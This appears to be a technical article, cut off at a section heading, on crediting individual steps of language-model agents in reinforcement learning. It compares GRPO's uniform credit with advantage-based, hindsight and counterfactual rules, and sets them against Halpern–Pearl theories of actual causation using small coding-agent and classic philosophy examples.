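# Rewarding Intermediate Actions for Causing Good Outcomes Rather Than Accompanying Them

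## The problem of crediting steps, and the cases that make it hard

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent takes a series of steps and receives a score, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. Often the score arrives only at the end, after dozens or thousands of steps, and the training procedure must determine how much each one contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Part of it is the old philosophical question of what it means for one event to cause another.

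Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands, has to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent reads the file that contains the bug, then runs a formatting check, which has no bearing on the bug. It drafts two fixes, applies the first and keeps the second in case the first fails. The tests pass, so the second fix stays unused.

Of these steps, reading the file and applying the first fix seem to deserve reward, while the formatting check does not. The but-for test, which calls a step a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, fails to distinguish the first fix, which repaired the program, from the formatting check, which did nothing. The program's tests would still have passed without the formatting check, but they would also have passed without the first fix, because the agent would have applied the second fix instead.

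### How an agent learns from reward

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent acts in an environment, which at any moment is in some *state*. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in each state. An action changes the state and may bring a reward. An *episode* is one complete run, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. The coding agent gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, so its return is either 1 or 0. Here, a *step* is anything the agent does before the outcome is final, such as a move in a game, a line of reasoning or a command.

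The *value* of a state, v(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it behaves as it usually does. With a pass-or-fail reward this is simply the probability of success. A second quantity, q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and behaves as usual afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is the difference between them:

advantage(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of repairing such a program before it reads the right file, and a 60% chance afterward. Reading the file then has an advantage of 0.2. The formatting check leaves the chance of success at 60%, so its advantage is zero.

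The *policy gradient* turns these numbers into learning. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and the gradient is the direction in which to change them so that the expected return, J, goes up:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ advantage(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at time t, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would make that action more likely. The advantage multiplies this change. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone. The formula adds up these pushes over the steps of an episode and averages over the episodes that the policy produces. (It leaves out any discount for later rewards.)

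No one knows the true advantages, so algorithms estimate them. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, go through the approximations one at a time. The basic method, REINFORCE, replaces q(s, a) with the return from a single episode, which is correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline that depends on the state but not on the action reduces the noise without changing the average direction of learning. The average direction stays the same because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to one, so the effects of giving every action the same credit cancel. If the baseline is v(s), the result is an estimate of the advantage.

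The same terms apply to language models, but what counts as a state or an action depends on the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes two settings. When a model writes out its reasoning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When a model works with tools, the action is more naturally its whole reply in one turn. The environment then returns the result of a command or the text of a web page, and part of the state stays hidden, such as the contents of files the model has not opened. In both settings, the reward usually comes only at the end.

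The two settings also differ in length. Zhang puts written reasoning at about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for some hard ones. Agents with tools commonly take 10 to 100 turns or more. In one software engineering set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

### One number for a whole episode

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group. In the simple form that Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use, the advantage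 of an episode is its reward minus the group's average reward:

advantage of episode i = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

If the coding agent makes eight attempts and two pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Some versions, including the one in *DRACO* (2026), also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the number but not how it is assigned to steps.

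Every token in the episode then receives that one number, as Mishra and colleagues prove. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, the return is the same from every token. The group average is also the same for every token, so the return minus the average cannot vary within an episode. In the passing attempt described above, reading the file, running the formatting check and applying the fix each get +0.75. An attempt that read the right file and then made a bad edit gets −0.25 for every step, including the reading.

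*ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods for training language models compute advantages from complete episodes, and both REINFORCE and GRPO attach the same signal to every token. PPO, an older algorithm, produces a separate estimate for each token, but it needs a second network trained to predict the value of each state.

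Uniform credit assigns the wrong value to individual steps, but the errors can cancel across attempts. If the agent runs its formatting check in four of the eight attempts, one that passes and three that fail, the check receives +0.75 once and −0.25 three times, for a total of zero. If the agent instead runs the check in both passing attempts and no others, the check receives +1.5, and the update makes it more likely. If that pattern was an accident, later groups of attempts will tend to reverse the update. Such accidents add noise to training, and the noise affects many more irrelevant steps in a long episode.

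Mishra and colleagues make the stronger claim that GRPO becomes biased when an agent collects rewards over several turns, because it subtracts the value of the starting state instead of the value of the current one. The gap they calculate is real, and it can make the credit for a single step very different from that step's advantage. But the gap depends only on what happened before the step, so by their own argument about baselines, it adds noise without changing the average direction of learning.

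They also trained a model with about four billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems. The learning signal from each group of attempts was concentrated in about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight attempts. Two attempts can produce at most two directions, so this result is informative mainly for the larger groups. Training still went faster with larger groups.

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described the problem of distributing credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Pignatelli and colleagues take their statement of the problem from him. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could have a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work if the decisions were sufficiently independent, but that such systems would be weak at solving problems. He proposed instead breaking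 a task into parts and defining success more locally.

Designers of language-model agents want finer credit for much the same reason. Jung and colleagues point out that uniform credit can reinforce mistakes in successful episodes and penalise useful progress in failed ones. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Remedies include networks that predict value, models that score each step, and new runs of the agent started partway through an episode. Jung and colleagues used such runs to check which stretches of a successful episode had raised the chance of success, and gave those stretches extra credit. Averaged over three agent tasks, this improved on GRPO by about 10% in relative terms for one small model and 7% for another. These gains suggest that finer credit can help training, but they do not establish that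 the steps given extra credit caused the successes.

Researchers also don't fully agree on what the finer number should measure. Pignatelli and colleagues found little discussion of how to define credit mathematically. Zhang warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into a single unspecified quantity. The differences between these measures matter most in a few situations, which are simple enough to write down in full.

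### Five small cases

Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation describe such situations with equations whose variables are 1 if something happened and 0 if it did not. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, explain that the equals sign works like assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left-hand side but not the reverse. To find out what would have happened without a step, one sets that step to 0, ignores the equation that normally determines it, and recalculates the rest.

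In the table, Y = 1 means success, which for the coding agent means the tests pass. The last column shows the result of the but-for test.

| Case | Equations | What happened | Is success lost without the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Y = A or B | A = 1, B = 1 | Without A: no. Without B: no. |
| Preemption | Y = A or B; B = not A | A = 1, B = 0 | Without A: no, because B then acts. |
| Coincidental | Y = A; C = A in every episode on record | A = 1, C = 1 | Without A: yes. Without C: no. |
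| Joint | Y = A and B | A = 1, B = 1 | Without A: yes. Without B: yes. |
| Needless precaution | Y = (not P) or D | P = 0, D = 1 | Without D: no. |

The *redundant* and *joint* cases come from a standard example about a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the forest is dry, either is enough to start the fire, but if it is wet, it takes both. The coding agent is in the redundant case if it applies two fixes and either would have worked. It is in the joint case if it must both find the bug and edit the right line. A rule that credits each step with the success that would be lost without it gives no credit for a success in the redundant case, and two successes' worth of credit for one success in the joint case. The events are the same in both cases (A happened, B happened, success followed), so a bare log of a successful episode isn't enough to tell them apart.

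In *preemption*, one step brings about the outcome and so keeps a backup from acting. The opening example is a case of this, where A is applying the first fix and B is applying the second. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria before the poison takes effect. Sharon's shot caused the death, although Victoria would have died anyway. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a similar example with a stabbing. Its tests target two archetypes, preemption and redundancy (which it calls overdetermination). The but-for test fails for both preemption and redundancy.

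Preemption differs in that only one of the two routes operated, and a model can represent this only if it has a variable for it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first. A model in which the bottle simply breaks when either child throws has the same form as the dry forest and does not distinguish between the two children. Adding variables for whose rock hit solves this. For a coding agent, the equivalent is a record of which fix the agent applied, as well as which fixes it had ready.

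A *coincidental* step accompanies success but does not influence it. The formatting check is coincidental if the agent runs it every time it applies a good fix and at no other time. C does not appear in the equation for Y, but it correlates perfectly with success. The cancellation that helped GRPO earlier requires attempts in which the check or the good fix occurs without the other, and here there are none. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, describe a related problem in a small simulated task, where the reward in one branch depends on the equivalent of a coin toss, regardless of the agent's last action. They argue that the last action should get zero credit there, even in episodes that end well.

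The *needless precaution* is an antidote given to someone who was never poisoned. A coding agent takes a similar precaution when it reinstalls a software library that already worked. The antidote contributed nothing, so zero looks like the right credit. If Y means that the patient survives, A that there was no poison, and D that a doctor gave the antidote, then Y = A or D, with A and D both equal to 1. The redundant case, in which two fixes both work, has the same equation and values. Yet most people would say that each of the two fixes deserves some credit and that the antidote deserves none. No rule based only on the equations and values can agree with both judgments. Halpern and Hitchcock call the general difficulty the problem of isomorphism, and respond to it by adding information about what is normal or expected.

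The but-for test gives the same answer, "no", for a fix that repaired the program, a formatting check and an unnecessary antidote. GRPO makes the opposite mistake and gives all three the same positive credit whenever the episode succeeds. An error about a single episode may cancel out over thousands of episodes, as it does for a formatting check that the agent runs equally often before successes and failures. Or it may leave the agent with a habit that doesn't improve the outcome. Which credit rules mislabel which of the five cases, and when does the mistake change what the agent learns to do?

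## What it means for an action to have caused an outcome

A credit rule can mislabel a step only if that step has a correct label. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for the correct label in theories of *actual causation*, which concern whether one particular event caused another. For example, "David's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causation, while "Smoking causes cancer" describes a tendency. The advantage of an action is closer to a tendency, because it averages over everything that might happen next, whereas actual causation depends on what did happen.

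### Causal models and the but-for test

The equations for the five cases are small examples of *structural causal models*, which also include background conditions that the modeller takes as given. As long as no variable depends on itself through a loop, the background conditions and the equations together determine every value. The coding agent with a second fix in reserve needs four variables:

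- A = 1 if the agent applies the first fix
- R = 1 if it has a second fix ready
- B = 1 if it applies the second fix
- Y = 1 if the tests pass

The background conditions set A = 1 and R = 1. The other two equations are:

B = R and (not A)
Y = A or B

So B = 0 and Y = 1. Halpern and Hitchcock use the same equations for an assassin with a backup.

The but-for test uses an *intervention*, which replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Setting A to 0 gives B = 1 and therefore Y = 1, so the first fix fails the test.

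What counts as a cause depends heavily on which variables the modeller includes. As Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), oxygen cannot be a cause of a fire in a model that has no variable for oxygen. Similarly, a line of an agent's reasoning cannot be a cause in a model that includes only the agent's commands.

These equations are deterministic, but a language model chooses its words partly at random. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) treats each random draw as a background condition. However, several causal models can fit an agent's behaviour equally well and still imply different answers about what would have happened in a given run. Suppose the agent applies its second fix in 80% of the runs in which it skips the first. We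 can't tell from that figure whether it would have applied the second fix in this run if it had skipped the first.

The but-for test misses causes in cases of preemption and redundant steps. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, considers these missed causes the test's problem and finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it does identify a contributor. Later definitions therefore tend to keep the but-for causes and add others.

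The philosopher David Lewis (1973) made an influential early addition in *Causation*. As Baltimore (2011) summarises the theory, one event causes another if a chain of but-for dependences connects them. In the coding example, the middle link could be the edited file. The edit depends on the agent's decision to apply the first fix. On Lewis's account, the passing tests also depend on the edit. Without the edit, the agent would still have chosen the first fix, which would somehow have failed to take effect. That choice would still have kept the second fix out of use, so the tests would have failed. In the closing pages of the paper, reprinted with his *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis rejects the kind of backward reasoning which says that without the edit the agent would never have chosen the first fix and would have used the second. Both links therefore hold, and the first fix is a cause.

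The argument works only if choosing the first fix rules out the second. Many agents instead run the tests and try the second fix if the first fails. Then the tests would eventually have passed even without the edit, so the chain breaks. The same problem arises with Suzy and Billy, the children who throw rocks at a bottle, because Billy's rock is also on its way at every moment before Suzy's lands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption eventually led Lewis to revise the theory fairly radically.

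The philosopher Ned Hall concluded instead that the word "cause" covers two relations. An effect *depends* on an event if the effect would not have happened without the event. An event *produces* an effect if it brings the effect about through a connected process. The first fix produces the success, although the success does not depend on it. If the agent instead cancels a script that would have erased the fix, the success depends on the cancellation, but the cancellation does not produce it.

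### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it with some of the other facts held fixed. They published versions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern simplified the definition in 2015 in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
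2. There is a set W of other variables, and another value x′ for X, such that the outcome does not happen if one sets X to x′ and holds every variable in W at its actual value.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

X can be one event or several. If it is several, Halpern calls each one a *part* of the cause. The set W, the values of its variables and the alternative x′ make up the *witness*, which shows that the outcome depended on X. If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any individual event that passes it is a cause. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

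In the preemption case, the witness variable is B, which we hold at 0 because the agent did not apply the second fix. If we then set A to 0, nothing repairs the program and the tests fail, so the first fix is a cause. Having the second fix ready is not a cause, because setting R to 0 changes nothing while the first fix is in place.

An experimenter can do something similar with a recorded run by removing a step. Letting the agent then carry on afresh is a *re-run ablation*, which corresponds to an empty witness. Keeping the other recorded steps unchanged is a *frozen ablation*, which corresponds to a witness containing all of them. In the preemption case, the re-run succeeds but the frozen run fails. Halpern's definition requires only that the outcome fails under some choice of what to freeze.

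In the joint case, each of the two steps passes the but-for test, so each is a cause. In the redundant case, removing one fix leaves the other in place, whatever else we hold constant, so neither fix is a cause alone. Because removing both makes the tests fail, the two fixes together are the cause, and each is part of it.

The formatting check is neither a cause nor part of one. Under any choice of witness, changing the check alone doesn't change the outcome, and the third condition excludes it from any larger group. This conclusion depends on knowing the equation for Y. If the check and the good fix always occur together, someone has to intervene to learn that equation.

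The needless precaution is a harder case. Let P = 1 if a software library is broken and D = 1 if the agent reinstalls it. Here the library works and the agent reinstalls it anyway, so P = 0 and D = 1. The tests would have passed without the reinstallation, so it is not a cause on its own. But they would have failed if the library had been broken and the agent had not reinstalled it. The working library and the reinstallation therefore form a joint cause, so the reinstallation counts as part of a cause, just as a redundant fix does.

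### How the versions differ

The 2001 and 2005 versions allow the witness to set other variables to values they did not actually have. We can therefore show that one of two redundant fixes is a cause by supposing that the agent never applied the other. The outcome then depends on the remaining fix. The same reasoning applies to either fix, so each is a full cause.

Without a limit on this freedom, an unused backup would also count as a cause, because having a second fix ready becomes decisive if we suppose the agent never applied the first. The 2001 version therefore requires that the candidate cause still be enough for the outcome under the supposed change, even if we return variables between the cause and the outcome to their actual values. The backup doesn't meet this requirement. With no first fix, and with B returned to its actual value of 0, the tests fail even though the second fix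 is ready.

Another example showed that the limit was too weak. A prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third person loads and fires another gun. In the actual events, the first person loads, the second does not fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts the first person's loading as a cause of death, because it allows one to suppose that the second person fired and the third did not, in which case the death depends on the loading. The 2005 version requires the check to hold even when one makes only some of the supposed changes. If one removes only the third person's shot, the prisoner lives, so the loading is not a cause.

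Even the 2005 version gives odd results. In a 17–2 vote between two candidates, only the winner's supporters are causes of the victory. If a third candidate is on the ballot but receives no votes, the loser's two supporters become causes too, because their votes would have mattered if enough of the winner's voters had switched to the third candidate. The 2015 version avoids this by requiring that any variables held fixed in the witness keep their actual values. Under that version, any eight of the winner's voters together form a cause.

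One weakness of the 2015 version is that a redundant step can go from being part of a cause to being a full cause when the modeller adds detail. In the dry forest, the lightning and the dropped match are each only part of the cause of the fire. Suppose the modeller adds variables recording whether the fire began through lightning alone, the match alone or both. If the first two are held at "no" and the lightning is removed, the fire can't start, so the lightning becomes a full cause. Halpern regards this as a feature, because including the mechanism suggests that the modeller cares about it. In credit assignment, a more detailed log can therefore change a step's credit even though the agent did the same things.

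Dyrkolbotn found another weakness in the 2015 definition. In the example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full lethal dose, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given nothing, the definition counts her act alone as the cause. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane's act becomes part of the cause, because Bob would have survived only if both women had acted differently. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's status should depend on options that Julie did not take. The same question arises in choosing a *default action*, the action substituted for the real one to work out what would have happened otherwise. A language model could have written almost anything at a given step, so someone has to decide which alternatives count.

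### Degrees of responsibility

All three versions of the definition treat causation as a yes-or-no matter, while training needs a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, derive one from the 2001 definition. If a step is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. Otherwise it is:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A step's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must be changed before the outcome depends on the step. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, 500 others must switch, so each has responsibility 1/501.

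Each redundant fix gets 1/2, because we must remove the other fix before the outcome depends on it. In the preemption case, the first fix gets 1, because the second fix was never used, so holding it unused changes nothing. Chockler and Halpern note that one might object to this in the rock-throwing example, because the witness has Billy throw accurately and miss even though Suzy's rock is not in the way. The equivalent for the coding agent is that it has a second fix ready, needs it and does not use it. If we rule out such situations, we have to suppose that there was no second fix, and the first fix's responsibility falls to 1/2.

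| Step | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two redundant fixes | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| First fix, with a backup ready | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | 1, or 1/2 if the backup must act when needed |
| Coincidental formatting check | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | 0 |
| One of two steps that are both needed | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 |
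| Needless reinstallation | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability. The voters' degrees of responsibility for a victory have no fixed total, since they add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the unanimous one.

Responsibility also assumes complete knowledge of the situation. Chockler and Halpern define a second quantity, *blame*, as the expected responsibility of an action, given what the person knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which. The one with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Like the marksmen, an agent acts before it knows which of its steps will affect the outcome.

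### What counts as normal

In the table, a needless reinstallation gets the same results as a redundant fix, as it must under any definition based only on equations and values. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) proposed adding information about what is typical, and Halpern and Hitchcock developed the idea. They rank possible situations by normality, and a witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened.

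Suppose that libraries typically work and that agents typically neither apply a given fix nor reinstall a library. The witness for the two redundant fixes is a situation in which the agent applies neither. This situation is more normal than the actual one, so both fixes count as causes. In the witness for the reinstallation, the library is broken and the agent does not reinstall it. Not reinstalling is more typical than reinstalling, but a broken library is less typical than a working one, so the witness and the actual situation cannot be ranked by normality. The witness therefore fails, and the reinstallation is not a cause.

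This result assumes that broken libraries are not the norm on the agent's machine. If they were, the witness would be more normal than the actual situation in both respects, and the needless reinstallation would count as a cause of success.

Halpern and Hitchcock also mention a remedy that needs no ranking: recording more of the mechanism. In the antidote example, one adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. It neutralised none. If that fact is held fixed, poison would have killed the victim, so the absence of poison is a cause of survival by itself and the antidote is no longer counted as a cause. For the coding agent, the log would have to record whether the reinstallation repaired anything.

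In a more troublesome example, two bodyguards stage a rescue. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the second adds poison only once the antidote is in. Most people do not think the antidote saved the victim, because without it there would have been no poison. Yet the example has the same structure as preemption. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause. Normality excludes this witness, which requires the second bodyguard to poison an unprotected drink, contrary to the plan.

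Experiments suggest that norms affect people's causal judgments. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each participant rated one statement, either that Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). The average rating was 2.2 for Smith and −1.2 for the assistant.

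The two acts have the same form in the equations. Both were necessary for the problem, so the but-for test and every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition count both as causes, and each has responsibility 1. When Justin Sytsma and colleagues repeated the study with a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller, with ratings of 4.05 for Smith and 2.51 for the assistant. In a version where Smith was also allowed to take pens, Smith's rating was 3.0 and the assistant's was 3.53. The assistant's rating rose by about one point even though the assistant did the same thing in both versions. Halpern and Hitchcock take this kind of shift as evidence that people compare candidate causes.

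*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. This supports the ordering, for example that each voter is less responsible for the result in a landslide, more than it supports the exact fractions. The pen studies also show that people consider something the fractions leave out.

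Halpern and Hitchcock accept that using normality makes actual causation depend partly on values and context, and they place the objective facts in the equations instead. Changing the normality ranking lets their framework reproduce at least four conflicting philosophical views about whether a neighbour's failure to water some flowers caused them to die. This makes the framework useful for describing disagreements, but it does not determine which ranking the designer of a training scheme should use.

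### Agents that respond to earlier steps

Most events in these examples do not depend on anyone's decision about how to respond to an earlier event, whereas an agent's later steps depend on its earlier steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues studied several agents acting over time, each with limited information, and found two cases in which familiar definitions lead to odd conclusions.

In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Under the but-for test applied to groups of actions, the cause of death is the early poisoning together with the later decision not to poison. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the later decision was a response to the first. Had the assassin held back at first, the water would have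 been clean at the second opportunity, and the assassin would have poisoned it then. Their property of *counterfactual eligibility* therefore allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when making that choice in the witness situation. In this case, the 2015 definition gives the answer they want, which is that the early poisoning alone was the cause.

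Suppose a bodyguard must put an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine. An assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death because the victim would survive if the antidote were moved to the wine while the poison stayed there. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim by choosing differently, because the assassin would have switched too. Normality makes matters worse here. If having the antidote and poison in the same drink is less normal, given what the assassin intends, then even the poisoning has no acceptable witness, and the death has no cause at all. The second property, *actual cause–witness minimality*, requires that no smaller combination of cause and witness would have been enough. Changing the assassin's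 action alone is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause.

The definition they propose works in three stages. The first is to find a smallest set of actions such that changing all of them would have prevented the outcome. The second is to compare, for each action in the set, what the agent knew when it acted with what it would have known in the changed run. The third is to sort the actions: those whose information stays the same are the cause, and the others belong to the witness. They found that the 2015 definition often violates both properties in a simulated card game.

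For the coding agent with a backup, the smallest set contains applying the first fix and not applying the second. Only the first fix is a cause, because the agent would have made the second decision with different information. A needless reinstallation is not a cause, because the definition considers only changes to actions, and the library's condition is not an action.

This definition treats redundant steps differently from every Halpern–Pearl version. Suppose an agent applies two fixes, one after the other, and either would have worked. The smallest set contains both. In the changed run, the agent has different information at the second decision, because it can observe that the first fix was not applied. The second fix therefore moves into the witness, and only the first is a cause. If two agents had each applied one fix without being able to observe the other, both would have caused the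 success. A language model usually has its earlier steps in context when it chooses the next one, so this definition would favour the earlier of two redundant steps even if they were equally good.

### Rival accounts and the cost of finding causes

Some researchers define causation in terms of sufficiency instead of dependence, so that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) argues that Pearl's work started from this idea but that Halpern and Pearl neglected it in their later definitions. Beckers combines six definitions of sufficiency with two interpretations of necessity, compares the twelve resulting definitions of causation, and recommends one.

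This change of approach is attractive for redundant steps because each fix was sufficient by itself, so each counts as a cause without supposing that the other was absent. But on a simple reading, the antidote was also sufficient for survival, so the needless precaution remains a problem. The approach also doesn't settle the case of Jane and Julie. As Dyrkolbotn notes, any sufficient set must include Julie's full dose, which makes Jane's half-dose unnecessary.

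Even with an agreed definition, finding the causes can take a lot of computation. Under the 2015 version, the witness can include any subset of the variables other than the candidate and the outcome. In a run of 64 turns, each turn has 63 others, so there are 2⁶³ possible witnesses, or about nine quintillion. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The 2001 and 2005 versions are harder still in general. According to *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), the early theoretical work offered only brute-force search, which is feasible for toy examples, and later researchers turned to general-purpose constraint solvers.

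Restricting the form of the model can reduce the computation needed. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) studies fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how component failures combine to make a system fail. Checking the 2015 definition on these diagrams takes only polynomial time, while checking the earlier versions remains NP-complete.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, from September 2026, replaces the question of whether at least one witness reveals a dependence with an average over many witnesses, which can be estimated by sampling. Its main example is a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her sex or only her credit score would not have helped, so neither is a cause under the but-for test. Holding fixed the fact that she never failed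 a credit check shows that her sex was the cause. The method ranks sex above credit when it uses witnesses, but credit above sex when it doesn't.

The method agreed with actual-causation verdicts on all ten of its synthetic checks. Under stated conditions, its score is positive exactly when a factor is an actual cause. Sampling can still miss a dependence that only a few witnesses reveal, and in the worst case it needs no less computation than a full search. The method needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise. For a coding agent, the nearest substitute is to restore the environment to an earlier point and run the agent again, which means running part of an episode for every sample.

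## What each credit rule measures, tested on the same cases

A training procedure has to assign a number to every step of every episode, using only runs that are practical to collect. Most proposed rules compare what happened with an alternative. They differ in what they change to get that alternative and in what else they allow to change as a result.

### Rules that compare chances of success

Uniform outcome credit, which GRPO uses, considers no alternative to the individual step:

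uniform credit = R − average R of the group

Credit based on the final outcome measures how well the whole attempt went compared with the agent's usual result. Some methods also discount this credit, multiplying it by a number γ slightly below 1 for every turn between the step and the reward. With γ = 0.99, the first of 64 turns gets 53% as much credit as the last. Discounting assumes that recent steps matter more, which is often false. Li and colleagues give the example of a student who studies hard and later turns over the returned exam paper to see the grade. Discounting would give more credit to turning over the paper than to the studying that earned the grade.

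The advantage needs extra runs or a trained network. With extra runs, one restores the state before the step, lets the agent finish several times from there, does the same from just after the step, and compares:

advantage ≈ success rate from after the step − success rate from before it

This measures how much the step raised the agent's chance of success.

*Hindsight credit assignment* (HCA) reverses the question. Given how the episode ended, how likely is it that the agent took this action? Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, write h(a | s, Z) for the probability that the agent took action a in state s, among episodes that went on to earn return Z. One of their two rules is:

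hindsight credit = (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) · Z

If the action is as common among episodes with this return as among all episodes, h equals π and the credit is zero. If the action is more common among successful episodes than among all episodes, the credit is positive.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, use similar probabilities in a rule called COCOA, short for Counterfactual Contribution Analysis:

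contribution = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

Here u is a rewarding outcome, which can simply be the reward itself.

When the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, these rules are closely related. By Bayes' rule, h(a | s, success) equals π(a | s) · q(s, a) / v(s). Substituting this into the formulas gives, for a successful episode:

- advantage = q − v
- hindsight credit = 1 − v/q
- COCOA contribution = q/v − 1

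All three rules compare the chance of success given the action (q) with the chance before the agent chose it (v). Their credits are always all positive, all negative or all zero. If reading the right file raises the coding agent's chance of success from 40% to 60%, that action gets a credit of 0.2, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the rule. So although COCOA has "counterfactual" in its name, it measures a tendency, like the advantage. Li and colleagues similarly note that in this literature "counterfactual" usually means taking the later outcome into account, rather than working out what would have happened in one particular run.

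The choice of outcome matters more than the choice of formula. Harutyunyan and colleagues' other rule measures how likely the action was given a state the agent reached later. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a slightly simplified version of this rule gives the same update as REINFORCE. The later state then reveals every earlier action, so each one looks essential to reaching it. This happens with a language model that writes out its reasoning, because its state contains all its earlier text. The rule would therefore credit every sentence equally. Using the reward as the outcome, instead of the later state, avoids this.

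The return-based rule has a different weakness. Because it multiplies by Z, it gives every failed episode zero credit when the reward is pass-or-fail. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the average update is still correct, assuming every action could have led to every possible return. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the rule is biased in many environments of interest. For example, suppose success requires a final step that the agent takes half the time. The true advantage is +0.5 for taking the step and −0.5 for skipping it. The rule gives 0.5 and 0, so the average push towards the step is half as strong as it should be.

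### Rules that keep part of the episode fixed

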